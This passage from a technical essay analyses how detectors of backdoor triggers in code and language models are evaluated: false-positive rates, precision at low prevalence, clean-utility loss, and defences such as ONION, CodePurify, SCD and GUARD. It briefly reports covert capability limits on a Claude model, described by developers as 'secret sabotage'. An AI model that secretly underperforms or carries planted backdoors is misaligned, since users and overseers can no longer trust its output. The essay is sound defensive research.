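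Yuan and colleagues may have calculated precision as if there were equal numbers of poisoned and clean samples, which would give 100 / (100 + 14.88), or 87.05%. Or the "false-positive rate" may be the share of flagged samples that are clean, in which case precision would be 100% − 14.88%, exactly the 85.12% in the table.

The other rows help to decide between them. The two explanations give almost the same precision when the false-positive rate is low, so the most useful rows are the six with rates above 10%:

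| Task and trigger | Listed false-positive rate | Listed precision | Precision with equal classes | Precision if the rate is over flagged samples | Precision at 1% poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defects, generated dead code | 14.88% | 85.12% | 87.05% | 85.12% | 6.4% |
| Defects, renamed variable | 23.43% | 77.56% | 81.02% | 76.57% | 4.1% |
| Clones, one of five tokens | 11.98% | 89.29% | 89.30% | 88.02% | 7.8% |
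| Clones, generated dead code | 12.39% | 89.04% | 88.98% | 87.61% | 7.5% |
| Clones, renamed variable | 15.58% | 86.78% | 86.52% | 84.42% | 6.1% |
| Code search, renamed variable | 20.31% | 83.36% | 83.12% | 79.69% | 4.7% |

The assumption of equal class sizes fits the last four rows to within 0.3 percentage points, and 16 of KillBadCode's 20 rows overall. The exact match in the first row may come from an error in that row or be a coincidence. Neither explanation fits the second row, and none of the 20 rows fits a prevalence of 1%.

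The table's figures for ONION are stranger still. For one attack on defect detection, the table lists 35.02% recall, a 67.64% false-positive rate and 9.41% precision. With that recall and false-positive rate, precision would be 34% if the classes were equal in size and 0.5% if 1% of inputs were backdoored. The precision column is therefore best ignored for every method in the table.

KillBadCode discarded 3,219 clean functions if 14.88% is the share of clean samples it flagged, but only about 38 if it is the share of flagged samples that were clean. Yuan and colleagues describe the rate as how often clean samples are misclassified, which supports the larger number.

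A precision of 6% isn't necessarily a serious problem for a data screen. CodeBERT was 63.12% accurate when trained on the functions left after screening, against 63.28% when trained on the full poisoned dataset. The filters also lower the false-positive rate to 2.04%. At that rate, the screen would discard about 441 clean functions, and its precision would be 33% if 1% of the functions were poisoned.

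Bayes' rule converts precision from one prevalence to another only if the detection and false-positive rates stay the same. That assumption is reasonable for a detector that classifies each input separately with a fixed threshold. KillBadCode classifies samples using information from the whole dataset, so its rates can change with the share of poisoned samples. In a test on code repair, its false-positive rate rose from 1.25% when 1% of samples were poisoned to 6.25% when half were.

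### Three quantities with one name

The second explanation for the 85.12% is plausible because other researchers define the false-positive rate that way. In their study of spectral signatures, Le and colleagues divide the number of clean samples flagged by the total number flagged, and cite four earlier papers on code backdoors alongside the definition. Statisticians usually call this quantity the false discovery rate. It equals one minus the precision, so it depends on how common backdoored samples are.

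The two definitions can give very different figures for the same result. Suppose 1% of a dataset is poisoned, and a screen discards 10% of the samples, including all the poisoned ones. The discarded clean samples are 9% of the dataset. The false-positive rate is 9 / 99, or 9.1%, by the usual definition and 9 / 10, or 90%, by Le and colleagues' definition. In the example with a million prompts, the two figures are 5% and 99.98%.

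The third quantity is the share of clean inputs that activate the backdoor. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* also calls this a false-positive rate, while *MEGen* (2024) calls it the "false triggered rate". In *MEGen*'s tests of a backdoored 7-billion-parameter Llama chat model on five datasets, the rate was at most 1.4% and mostly below 0.5%.

This third rate can affect what a detector's alarms mean. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* reports a rate of 0.2–0.3% for two-word triggers. At that rate, a million prompts would include 2,000 to 3,000 innocent requests that activate the backdoor, compared with ten that an attacker sent. If a detector caught these innocent requests as reliably as the planted triggers, about 4–6% of its alarms would be on prompts that activate the backdoor, instead of 0.02%.

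### Attacks that arrive together

The figures so far are for single alarms when triggered prompts are spread thinly through the traffic, but an attacker may send many at once. If 1,000 of the 10,000 prompts in one hour are triggered, the prevalence for that hour is 10%, and 69% of the alarms at UNMASK's operating point are true. The operator doesn't know the prevalence in advance, but a burst of that size would be obvious because the hourly number of alarms would rise from about 500 to more than 1,400.

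Small attacks don't noticeably change the total number of alarms. At a 5% false-positive rate, a million clean prompts produce 50,000 alarms, with a standard deviation of about 220 if the alarms are independent. Raising the total by three standard deviations would take about 700 triggered prompts, and ordinary changes in what users ask for could easily change it more.

Grouping alarms by account is more promising. Suppose the million prompts come from 100,000 accounts that send ten each, and all ten triggered prompts come from one account. The operator investigates only accounts with at least seven flagged prompts. The attacker's account will almost certainly reach seven. If false alarms are independent, a clean account has about a 1 in 12 million chance of reaching seven, so the expected number of clean accounts investigated is below 0.01.

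However, false alarms are unlikely to be independent, because a user with unusual code will tend to get them repeatedly. Suppose 1,000 of the accounts belong to C programmers for whom the false-positive rate is 32%. Each then has a 1.5% chance of at least seven alarms, so the operator would investigate about 15 innocent accounts and the guilty one. Finding one guilty account in 16 is still about 300 times better than one true alarm in 5,000. An attacker can defeat the method by using ten accounts, and the method doesn't work at all for triggers that innocent users type by chance.

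Axelsson describes the general issue as the unit of analysis, meaning how much data a detector examines before it makes a decision. Quinzan, Munir and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Contaminated Code-Generation Prompt Batches via Influence Functions*, chose a whole batch of prompts. Their method, CodeSIFT, looks for prompts that lead a model to write insecure code, whether or not the model has a backdoor:

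1. For each prompt, CodeSIFT samples several answers from the model.
2. It estimates how far the model's parameters would move if training gave each answer a little extra weight. Apart from a constant, this is the size of H⁻¹g, where g is the gradient of the model's loss on the answer and H describes the curvature of its training loss. An answer unlike the training data should cause a larger movement.
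3. It averages these estimates for each prompt and compares the batch's scores with those of known benign prompts, using a t-test, a standard test for a difference between two averages.
4. It flags the batch if its average is higher by more than chance would explain, at a false-positive rate the operator chooses.

Quinzan and colleagues wrote 400 malicious and 400 benign Python tasks and tested three code models with 3 to 7 billion parameters. On tasks about logins and permissions, the AUROC was between about 0.6 and 0.85 at the lowest share of malicious prompts they tried, and close to 1 when 40–50% of the batch was malicious. On tasks about cloud systems and networks, the AUROC peaked between 0.88 and 0.98. Larger batches also raised the AUROC. The measured false-positive rate stayed close to the chosen rate across the range from 1% to 9%.

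A simplified calculation shows how much detection depends on the share of malicious prompts. Suppose malicious prompts score two standard deviations higher than benign ones on average, and a batch contains 100 prompts. The average score of a clean batch has a standard deviation one-tenth that of a single prompt's score. Ten malicious prompts raise the batch average by 0.2 of a single-prompt standard deviation, and a test with a 1% false-positive rate flags the batch about 37% of the time. One malicious prompt raises the average by only 0.02, and the test flags that batch 1.7% of the time, compared with 1% for a clean batch.

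A million prompts make 10,000 such batches. If all ten triggered prompts are in one batch, the test produces about 100 false alarms and has a 37% chance of a true one, so its precision is about 0.4%. This is 20 times the precision for single prompts, but each batch alarm covers 100 prompts. CodeSIFT can't identify the malicious prompts within a batch, so the operator would have to examine about 10,000 prompts for a 37% chance of finding the ten. The prompt detector flags 50,000 prompts, almost certainly including all ten. If the ten are spread over ten batches, the batch test has almost no chance of finding them.

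CodeSIFT might also fail on planted backdoors for a different reason. Quinzan and colleagues expect malicious answers to be unlike the model's training data, but a backdoored model has trained on the attacker's target many times. If the model gives every token of the target a probability close to 1, the gradient g and the estimated movement are both close to zero. A triggered prompt could then score lower than a clean one, but CodeSIFT tests only for higher averages.

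## What a false alarm costs the person using the model

When triggers are rare, nearly every alarm flags an ordinary request. The harm to the person who sent it depends on whether the system refuses the request, purifies it, sends it for human review or passes it to a weaker model.

### The clean-utility formula

Clean utility is how well the model and its defence together do the task on clean inputs. If f is the false-positive rate, then:

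clean utility = (1 − f) × normal performance + f × performance on wrongly flagged inputs

Suppose a code assistant has a Pass@1 of 80% and its detector flags 5% of clean prompts. If the assistant refuses those prompts, it solves none of them, and clean utility is 0.95 × 80%, or 76%. If it repairs them and solves 70% of them, clean utility is 76% + 0.05 × 70%, or 79.5%. Refusal therefore lowers clean utility by four percentage points, compared with half a point for repair.

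The gap widens as the false-positive rate rises:

| False-positive rate | Clean utility with refusal | Clean utility with a repair that succeeds 70% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 79.2% | 79.9% |
| 5% | 76.0% | 79.5% |
| 15% (about LCF's rate) | 68.0% | 78.5% |
| 59% (OSeqL on CodeBERT defect detection) | 32.8% | 74.1% |

A detector that raises many false alarms may be tolerable if the response to an alarm is mild, but it would make the assistant nearly useless if every alarm led to a refusal.

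These sums assume that the flagged prompts are about as hard as the rest. Detectors tend to flag unusual code, which may also be code the model handles badly. Suppose the model normally solves only 40% of the prompts that the detector wrongly flags. Refusing them then costs 0.05 × 40%, or two points instead of four. In general:

loss = f × (normal performance on the flagged inputs − performance on them after the alarm)

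Users may not mind the smaller loss any less, because a refusal on a hard function may waste more of their time than one on an easy function they could write without help. The 70% success rate for repairs is also doubtful on unusual code, because a model that fills in a masked name or statement tends to choose something common.

An average over all users also doesn't show that some users get many more false alarms than others. In the earlier example of a threshold set mostly on Python prompts, a customer who worked only in C had a false-positive rate of 32%. If the system refused flagged prompts, that customer's clean utility would be 54%, while the company's average would stay at 76%.

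### Losses measured on clean code

Mu and colleagues measured how three input defences affect clean code. ONION deletes improbable words, OSeqL looks for one decisive line, and CodePurify replaces the most influential name or statement when the pattern of influence looks suspicious. Each figure is an average over eight backdoored models, with accuracy for detection tasks and BLEU for repair:

| Task and model | No defence | ONION | OSeqL | CodePurify |
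|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defect detection, CodeBERT | 62.5% | 58.0% | 58.0% | 62.3% |
| Defect detection, CodeT5 | 60.5% | 56.4% | 52.3% | 59.6% |
| Clone detection, CodeBERT | 96.9% | 95.9% | 94.8% | 96.6% |
| Clone detection, CodeT5 | 97.3% | 96.1% | 94.5% | 95.8% |
| Program repair, CodeBERT | 83.3 | 47.8 | not applicable | 83.1 |
| Program repair, CodeT5 | 83.6 | 57.4 | not applicable | 83.5 |

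CodePurify lowers scores by 0.1 to 1.5 points, the smallest drop of the three methods in every row except clone detection with CodeT5, where ONION's drop is slightly smaller. With OSeqL, the model scores 52.3% on defect detection, below the 54% it would get by labeling every function safe.

Small average losses can hide large losses for the few people whose code the defence rewrites. On program repair, the version of CodePurify that rewrites every input had BLEU scores 25% lower than the normal version on CodeBERT and 32% lower on CodeT5, drops of roughly 21 and 27 points. If wrongly flagged functions lose about as much as typical ones, the clean-utility formula can be solved for the share of clean functions that CodePurify rewrote. On CodeBERT, an average loss of 0.15 points, at 21 points per rewritten function, gives a share of about 0.7%. The share for CodeT5 is about 0.5%.

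These are estimates, partly because BLEU for a whole test set isn't a simple average over functions. But they suggest that CodePurify does well on repair because it rarely raises an alarm, and that its rewriting does a lot of damage.

### Reversed answers

OSeqL flags an input only when shortening the code flips the model's label. Mu and colleagues probably responded to each alarm by using the label for the shortened code. If so, every false alarm reversed the model's answer, which corrected some answers that had been wrong. If OSeqL flags a fraction f of clean inputs, and the model's accuracy on those flagged inputs is a, overall accuracy falls by f × (2a − 1).

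On defect detection with CodeBERT, OSeqL lowered accuracy by 4.5 points. In their own test, Hussain and colleagues found a false-positive rate of 59% for this combination. The two figures are consistent if the model is right on about 54% of the functions that OSeqL flags. Out of 1,000 clean functions, OSeqL would then turn about 320 correct answers into wrong ones and about 274 wrong answers into correct ones. A developer would see more than half of the model's answers change, even though accuracy would fall by less than five points.

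The figures for clone detection are harder to reconcile. Both models are about 97% accurate on this task, so they have few wrong answers for OSeqL to correct by accident. Accuracy fell by two or three points, so OSeqL can't have reversed more than about 8% of the answers. Yet Hussain and colleagues found that it flagged 87% of clean pairs with CodeBERT and 79% with CodeT5.

The choice of test pairs may explain most of this. Only 13% of the pairs in Mu and colleagues' test set are clones. Deleting a line can easily make two clones look different but will rarely make two unrelated methods look alike. If OSeqL flagged 79% of the clones and nothing else, it would flag about 10% of all pairs. The false-positive rate for a clone detector can therefore depend heavily on the share of clean pairs that are clones.

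### Why deletion damages code

ONION lowers accuracy by one to five points on the detection tasks, but it lowers the BLEU score for repair by 26 to 36 points. A classifier can often still label a damaged function correctly, whereas a repair model has to write out the whole function, most of which is copied from the faulty one. If ONION deletes a variable name from the input, the model has to guess the name or leave it out.

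Deleting a word usually does less damage to prose than to code, because prose is much more redundant. In the film-review example, ONION deleted the word "screen" from a sentence, and a reader could still tell whether the reviewer liked the film. In code, deleting the `!` from `if (!ready)` reverses the condition, and deleting a variable's declaration breaks every later line that uses the variable.

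Mu and colleagues replace suspicious elements instead of removing them for this reason. Replacing an identifier everywhere in a function usually preserves what the function does, but replacing a statement often changes it. In their tests, CodePurify did more harm to clean inputs when it masked only statements than when it masked only identifiers. Even renaming an identifier consistently can break code in another file that uses the old name.

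BLEU can miss such damage. It compares the sequences of one, two, three and four tokens in the model's output with those in a reference. Suppose a correct function has 40 tokens, and the model's version differs only in having `<` where the reference has `<=`. The wrong token spoils one of the 40 single tokens, two of the 39 pairs, three of the 38 triples and four of the 37 runs of four:

BLEU = 100 × (39/40 × 37/39 × 35/38 × 33/37)^(1/4) = 93

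The function scores 93 out of 100 but may still read past the end of an array. A correct repair can also score badly if it uses different variable names. The gap between resemblance and correctness is large in program repair, where models with BLEU scores above 80 reproduce the programmer's exact repair less than a fifth of the time.

Pass@1 is the better measure for models that write code because running the program against tests avoids both problems. Two defences for code generation have Pass@1 results.

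### Semantic Consensus Decoding

Semantic Consensus Decoding (SCD), the defence that Yang and colleagues designed for models that write Verilog, never raises an alarm. A small model reduces each request to its functional requirements, and the code model reads both versions. At each step, the code model gives every possible next token two scores, one based on the full request and one on the reduced request. SCD combines them:

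combined score = reduced score + w × (full score − reduced score)

w = exp(−1.5 × D)

D is the root-mean-square difference between the two sets of scores over the whole vocabulary. If the sets are identical, D is 0, w is 1 and the full request determines the output. If D is 0.1, the full request keeps 86% of its extra influence, and if D is 1, it keeps 22%.

SCD has no false-positive rate because it has no threshold. It reduces the influence of every clean request to some extent, and only a test on all requests together can measure the harm.

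Yang and colleagues prove that a trigger can add at most 0.25 to a token's score under these settings, but the proof assumes that D is about as large as the trigger's effect on that token. D is an average over the vocabulary. If a trigger raised the score of one token out of 32,000 by 10 and didn't change the others, D would be only 0.056 and the token would keep 9.2 of the 10. The triggers in their experiments probably changed many scores at once, since SCD cut the average attack success rate from 89% to about 2%. A harmless phrase that changes many scores slightly would also lose influence.

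The table gives the average Pass@1 over three attacks on VerilogEval, a set of 156 hardware tasks. ONION here removes the five most suspicious tokens from every prompt:

| Model | Clean model, clean prompts | Backdoored model, triggered prompts | The same with ONION | The same with SCD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-7B | 35.3% | 35.9% | 29.9% | 44.2% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-7B | 42.3% | 41.9% | 36.5% | 42.5% |
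| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 41.7% | 45.9% | 39.5% | 44.7% |

SCD seems to raise CodeLlama's score by more than eight points, which Yang and colleagues attribute to the reduced requests being clearer. But the improvement may instead come from scoring different sets of tasks with and without SCD. CodeLlama's scores with SCD are 43.18%, 47.62% and 41.67% for the three attacks, and no whole number of tasks out of 156 gives either of the first two. The published scores and attack success rates fit totals of 132 tasks for one attack and 84 for each of the other two. Yang and colleagues may have left out the remaining tasks, perhaps because something failed on them. If the missing tasks all counted as failures, CodeLlama's average with SCD would be 28%, below its score without a defence.

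The results for the other two models do fit 156 tasks. On average, DeepSeek-Coder solved one more task with SCD and Qwen2.5-Coder solved two fewer, so any effect on Pass@1 was too small to measure.

An ordinary user needs to know Pass@1 on clean prompts with SCD running, which is not among these scores. Yang and colleagues compared a clean model on clean prompts with defended, backdoored models on triggered prompts. The triggers were phrases such as "Make sure the code is correct", which hardly change the task, so clean prompts would probably give similar results, and testing them would be easy.

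The small model that reduces requests is the most likely source of harm to clean ones. Two Verilog engineers checked 100 of its reductions and judged 80 complete and 17 slightly flawed. The other three had lost enough information to affect the code. One cause was wording such as "efficient implementation", which can be either filler or a real constraint.

An extreme version of the defence shows how much a bad reduction could hurt the model's accuracy. It replaced the reduced request with just the module's name and its list of inputs and outputs. This stopped every attack on Qwen2.5-Coder, but Pass@1 fell from 45.9% to 17.1%. The shorter prompt often left it unclear what to build, because an adder and a multiplier, for example, can have the same inputs and outputs.

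### GUARD

Some code assistants use a small extra model to plan a program in plain English before a larger model writes it. *GUARD* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2025) defends such planning models against an attack whose trigger is a pair of bold-text markers around a word in the request. When the trigger is present, the backdoored planner changes an operator in the plan, for example from a plus to a minus, and the code model then follows the faulty plan.

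GUARD uses the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 to check whether each plan solves the problem and to look for odd formatting that might be a trigger. If DeepSeek-R1 finds a fault, GPT-3.5 writes a new plan, using as examples the plans for three similar problems from samples that passed the check. Jin and colleagues assume that the defender has the training data, so GUARD is partly a way to screen that data.

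The Pass@1 results on HumanEval are as follows:

| Code model | No attack | Attack, no defence | Attack, GUARD |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder, 1.3B | 52.4% | 57.1% | 66.7% |
| DeepSeek-Coder, 6.7B | 76.2% | 71.4% | 81.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 1.5B | 42.9% | 42.9% | 47.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 7B | 76.2% | 76.2% | 81.0% |

HumanEval has 164 problems, but every score in the table is a multiple of 1/21, so the scores seem to come from only 21 problems, each worth nearly five points. GUARD's improvements over the undefended models are one or two problems each. On a second set, OpenEval, the scores are multiples of 1/22. With GUARD, one model solved one more problem than it did undefended, another solved two more, and the other two solved the same number.

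With all four models, GUARD's HumanEval score is higher than the score with no attack. If that isn't chance, it may be because GPT-3.5 writes better plans than the small planner. A false alarm could then help the user by replacing the original plan with a better one. In the clean-utility formula, performance on wrongly flagged inputs would be higher than normal performance. However, that would be an argument for using GPT-3.5 to write every plan, since GUARD already runs a reasoning model to check each one.

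All of GUARD's scores are from systems under attack. Neither its false-positive rate nor its effect on a clean planner follows from them.

### Refusal and fallback in Claude Fable 5

The best 2026 figures on blocked coding requests come from the classifiers that Anthropic released with its model Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. These classifiers look for requests about hacking, biology and chemistry, or copying the model's abilities, not for backdoor triggers, so their false-positive rates are little help in estimating those of UNMASK or ConfGuard. But the classifiers do interrupt ordinary programmers, and independent testers have measured the effects.

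When a classifier flags a request in one of Anthropic's own applications, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead and the user gets a notice. Anthropic calls this a far better experience than a refusal. At launch, it reported that the classifiers flagged requests in fewer than 5% of sessions.

The clearest comparison of refusal and fallback covers a later version of the model. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) gives results on Terminal-Bench 2.1, where a model carries out tasks by typing commands into a computer. The older models had to step in on 23 of 267 tasks, or 8.6%. The overall score was 85.0% with their help and 79.0% if those 23 tasks counted as failures. The difference is 16 tasks, so the fallback succeeded on 16 of the 23, or 70%. On the other 244 tasks, the success rate was 86.5%. Put into the clean-utility formula, these figures give:

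0.914 × 86.5% + 0.086 × 70% = 85%

Refusals lowered the score by six points more than the fallback did. The gap can be much larger when classifiers flag more prompts. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that, on a set of graduate-level science questions, Claude Fable 5 scored 93.2% with the fallback and 55.6% when refusals counted as failures.

Fallback can also burden the user. After a report that researchers had got around the safeguards, Anthropic added a stricter classifier. It acknowledges in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that this classifier flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. The company describes this as a "safety margin", meaning that it deliberately sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless so that fewer dangerous ones get through.

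Mercor's *Fable 5 is back* reports a Pass@1 of 54.8% for the model on a software-engineering test after this change, roughly ten points lower than in June. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 45.3%. If rerouted tasks were no harder than the rest, Opus 4.8 would have had to take over about half of all tasks to cause that drop. A smaller share could have the same effect if the classifier mostly flagged tasks on which Fable 5 does much better than Opus 4.8, or if changing models partway through a task further reduces performance.

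False alarms do further harm when the system hides its response to them, because users can't tell a false alarm from a weak model. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Anthropic dropped a policy of covertly limiting the model's use for AI research after developers accused the company of "secret sabotage". CodePurify would raise the same problem if it rewrote code without notifying users. A developer who asks about one function and gets an answer about a slightly different one could spend an hour looking for a bug that isn't there.

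A second check can catch some false alarms before they reach the user. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* describes a probe in Claude Opus 5 that reads the model's activations on every request and passes anything suspicious to a second stage. Opus 5 falls back less often than Fable 5. If a first check wrongly flags 5% of clean requests and a second wrongly confirms a tenth of those, 0.5% of clean requests are affected, and the second check, which is slower, runs on about one request in twenty. But an attack gets through if it fools either check.

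### Fifty calls in one session

A coding agent may call the model dozens of times to complete one task. If the detector checks each call and false alarms are independent, the chance of at least one in n calls is:

1 − (1 − f)^n

At a false-positive rate of 1% per call, a session of 50 calls has a 39% chance of at least one false alarm. At a rate of 5%, the chance is 92%. To keep the chance of a false alarm during the session to 5%, the rate per call has to be about 0.1%.

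Raising an alarm in fewer than 5% of sessions is therefore very different from raising one on 5% of prompts. If every session had 50 independent calls, Anthropic's per-session figure would correspond to at most one alarm in 1,000 calls.

If a refusal ends the task, the risk of losing the task to a false alarm grows with each call. With a detector that flags one clean call in 100, an agent that makes 50 calls per task and would otherwise complete 80% of its tasks would complete 0.99⁵⁰ × 80%, or 48%. An agent that can rephrase the request or switch to another model would lose far fewer tasks to false alarms. Purification wouldn't stop the agent, but one altered name early in the session could leave it with inconsistent files.

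Real calls aren't independent, because an agent usually resends the earlier part of its conversation with each call, including the files it has read. If one of those files sets off the detector, it may do so on every later call. Retrying won't help, and the agent may be unable to continue until someone removes the file from its context.

This clustering puts more alarms in fewer sessions. Suppose the detector flags half the calls from 2% of users and none from anyone else. The average rate is still 1%, but 98% of users never see an alarm, while the other 2% can expect about 25 in every session of 50 calls.

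### Waiting and reviewing

The clean-utility formula leaves out time, though most detectors delay every input, including those they pass. Mu and colleagues measured a delay of 0.45 seconds for OSeqL on defect detection and 1.07 seconds on clone detection. Hussain and colleagues' own measurements were 3.5 and 6 seconds, perhaps because they used slower hardware or ran fewer queries at once.

At 0.01 seconds per function, scanning a project with 10,000 functions would take less than two minutes without OSeqL. With OSeqL, the scan would take 75 minutes at the faster speed and nearly ten hours at the slower one. Either might be acceptable overnight, but in an editor that checks code as the programmer types, even half a second per function would be irritating.

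SCD takes 50 to 200 milliseconds to reduce each request, then runs the code model twice for every token. Yang and colleagues report about 1.5 seconds for a 512-token answer after optimisation. These delays accumulate when an agent calls the model repeatedly. UNMASK's 0.95-second check on LLaDA-8B would take about 48 seconds in total over 50 calls, even if the prompts stayed short.

Human review is even more burdensome. If a developer took 30 seconds to check each line that OSeqL reports, the 594 false alarms per 1,000 clean functions on CodeBERT would take about five hours. Filtering out the lone braces would reduce that to a little over two hours. With a detector that had a 5% false-positive rate, checking the false alarms would take 25 minutes.

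Reviewers who no longer trust the alarms may also miss real attacks. Suppose a detector catches 99.8% of triggers, but a tired reviewer dismisses half of the true alarms along with the false ones. The detector and reviewer together then catch only 49.9% of triggers. Users waiting for their code to be approved also have a reason to want a quick review.

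## Reporting detection and false alarms together

A detection rate or a false-positive rate means little on its own, because a useless detector can score perfectly on either one. It can catch every trigger by flagging every input, or raise no false alarms by flagging nothing. The best way to combine the two rates depends on how rare triggers are and how harmful each kind of mistake is.

### One rate without the other

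In the August 2026 tests on robot instructions in *TrapVLA*, the researchers asked Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, whether each of 185 prompts had been maliciously modified. Each of the 37 tasks had one clean prompt and four triggered versions. Codex called all 185 prompts clean, so its false-positive rate was a perfect 0%, but its detection rate was also 0%.

The test was hard because Codex received one prompt at a time and had no access to the backdoored model. The triggers were ordinary phrases, such as "From the robot's perspective," so nothing in a prompt showed that anyone had tampered with it.

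Codex labeled all 185 prompts as clean, so its accuracy was 20%, because 37 of them were clean. If it had labeled every prompt as an attack, its accuracy would have been 80%, but it would have been no better at telling attacks from clean prompts. Balanced accuracy, the average of the shares classified correctly in each group, is 50% in both cases.

Accuracy is even less informative when attacks are rare. Gao and colleagues include it among their measures for CodeTracer, which searched 80,000 clean files and 20 poisoned ones in most of their tests. A tool that flagged nothing would be 99.975% accurate on those files. Any tool with more than 20 false alarms would score lower, even if it found every poisoned file, and CodeTracer had at least 25.

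An average detection rate can also hide a trigger that the detector never catches, and an attacker could choose that trigger. At its most aggressive threshold, ONION caught 57% of the triggered robot prompts. It caught 36 of 37 for each of two triggers, 12 of 37 for another and none for "From the robot's perspective,".

The 57% also depends on counting a detection only when ONION deleted part of the trigger. At the default threshold, ONION deleted part of the trigger in 4 of the 148 triggered prompts, or 3%, but it deleted other words from 130 of them. If any deletion counted as an alarm, ONION would detect at least 88% of the triggered prompts but would also flag 78% of the clean ones.

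### F1, AUROC and low false-positive rates

*A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (2025) reviews the measures used in papers at three machine-learning conferences in 2024. Accuracy was the most common measure at two of them, followed by AUROC, and AUROC was the most common at the third. F1, the main measure for OSeqL, obscures false alarms on balanced test sets, where a detector that flags every input still scores 0.67.

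AUROC doesn't reward flagging everything, but it can give nearly the same score to detectors that perform very differently in use. Wang and colleagues compared UNMASK with several older methods. These are the results for three of them on the same 200 prompts, for a backdoor that bypassed the safety training of Dream-7B:

| Method | AUROC | Detection rate at a 5% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
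| ONION | 0.897 | 51% |
| Average improbability of the prompt's tokens | 0.893 | 64% |
| IMBERT, which measures how sensitive the model's predictions are to each token | 0.892 | 27% |

ONION has the highest AUROC of the three methods but catches fewer triggers than the method below it. IMBERT's AUROC is almost identical, but it catches about half as many triggers as ONION.

This happens because AUROC averages the detection rate over all false-positive rates from 0% to 100%, including those above 50%, where nobody would want to run a detector. *The Science of Detecting LLM-Generated Texts* (2023) gives an extreme example. One detector identifies 1% of machine-written texts perfectly and guesses on the rest, while another is right 50.5% of the time on all texts. Both have an AUROC of about 0.505, but at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the first would catch about 1.1% of machine-written texts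 and the second only about 0.1%.

Security researchers often report the detection rate at one low false-positive rate. *On the impact of dataset size and class imbalance* (2022) uses 1% for malware detectors, partly because users may abandon a detector that raises too many false alarms. *SeqMIA* (2024), on attacks that reveal whether a model was trained on a particular sample, gives 0.1% as an example. Experts consulted for *Is AUC the best measure for practical comparison of anomaly detectors?* (2023) said that antivirus software needs a rate of about 0.01% or lower.

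UNMASK's 100 clean prompts are too few to give a detection rate at 0.1%, since a single false alarm is already 1%.

A single point on the curve also doesn't show how a detector performs at nearby thresholds. Researchers can publish the full ROC curve with the false-positive rate on a logarithmic scale, as *SeqMIA* does. The range from 0.1% to 1% then takes up as much space as the range from 10% to 100%. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020) recommends drawing the curve only up to a workable false-positive rate and calculating the area under that part. It also recommends discussing false alarms alongside how common harmless inputs are, so that readers can judge how much work the false alarms would create.

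If reviewers can check only a fixed number of inputs a day, the most useful measure may be how many of the highest-scoring inputs are real attacks. This measure fits a security team better than a code assistant, which can respond to every alarm automatically.

### Expected cost

A curve shows the available operating points but not which one to choose. That choice requires a cost for each mistake. If p is the prevalence, d the detection rate and f the false-positive rate, then:

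expected cost per input = p(1 − d) × cost of a miss + (1 − p)f × cost of a false alarm

*Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics* (2022) describes expected cost as a family of measures, one for each choice of costs. *Does the evaluation stand up to evaluation?* (2023) argues that measures of this kind follow from decision theory, while F1, AUROC, precision and balanced accuracy don't. Under decision theory, each outcome has a value, and the values add up across inputs. F1 isn't such a sum, because the effect of one more false alarm depends on how many other inputs the detector got right.

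Suppose a service receives a million prompts, of which 1 in 10,000 contains a trigger. It can use either of two detectors:

| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | 99% | 80% |
| False-positive rate | 10% | 0.1% |
| Missed triggers, out of 100 | 1 | 20 |
| False alarms | 99,990 | 1,000 |
| Precision | 0.1% | 7.4% |
| AUROC from this one operating point | 0.945 | 0.900 |
| F1 on a balanced test set | 0.95 | 0.89 |
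| F1 at a prevalence of 1 in 10,000 | 0.002 | 0.14 |

Detector A has a higher AUROC than detector B and a higher F1 on a balanced test set. At the real prevalence of triggers, A catches 19 more of them but raises about 98,990 more false alarms. A is the better choice only if missing one trigger is worse than raising about 5,200 false alarms (98,990 / 19).

B isn't always worth running either. Compared with having no detector, it stops 80 attacks but raises 1,000 false alarms, so it is worth running only if a missed attack does more than 12.5 times as much harm as a false alarm.

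The system's response to an alarm can change which detector is better. If each false alarm leads to a refusal that takes two minutes of a programmer's time, 5,200 of them waste about 170 hours. A missed attack that exposes a company's passwords could easily do more harm than that, but one that adds a silly message to a program wouldn't. If each false alarm only causes a two-second delay for a second check, the break-even point drops to less than three hours, and A becomes much more attractive.

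Prevalence matters just as much. In general, A is better if the cost of a miss, measured in false alarms, is greater than:

(f_A − f_B)(1 − p) / ((d_A − d_B)p)

The break-even point is 52 false alarms at a prevalence of 1 in 100 and about 520,000 at 1 in a million. Nobody knows the prevalence of backdoor triggers in real traffic, so a researcher comparing two detectors should give the break-even point for several prevalence values.

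These calculations treat every miss as a separate loss, which probably makes A look better than it is. A team could investigate B's roughly 1,080 alarms but not A's 100,000. If all 100 triggered prompts contain the same trigger, the team using B would soon find it and could search for it directly, which would prevent many of B's 20 misses.

### Whether detection prevents attacks

The cost formula assumes that each detected trigger is one attack prevented. For tools that screen training data, Le and colleagues found that this assumption can be badly wrong. They studied the spectral signature, which works as follows:

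1. Train a model on the suspect dataset and record its internal representation of each sample, which is a list of numbers.
2. Subtract the average representation from each one.
3. Find the direction in which the representations vary most.
4. Score each sample by the square of its distance from the average along that direction.
5. Discard the highest-scoring samples and train a new model on the rest.

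If **r** is a sample's representation, **m** the average and **v** the direction, the score is:

score = ((**r** − **m**) · **v**)²

The method assumes that a trigger shifts all the poisoned samples in the same direction, so they stand out along it. For code, researchers usually use the ten directions with the most variation instead of one.

Le and colleagues tested 28 configurations, which combined seven values for the number of directions (from 1 to 50), representations from two models, and two shares of data to discard. They tested each configuration against three kinds of trigger at three poisoning rates, for 252 settings in total. They measured how often the attack still succeeded after retraining, then compared this with recall (the share of poisoned samples discarded) and the share of retained samples that were clean, both of which take less computation.

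The table gives the rank correlation of each measure with actual protection. A value of 1 means that the measure puts the settings in exactly the right order, and 0 means that it is no guide at all:

| Poisoning rate | Recall | Share of retained samples that are clean |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.86 | 0.87 |
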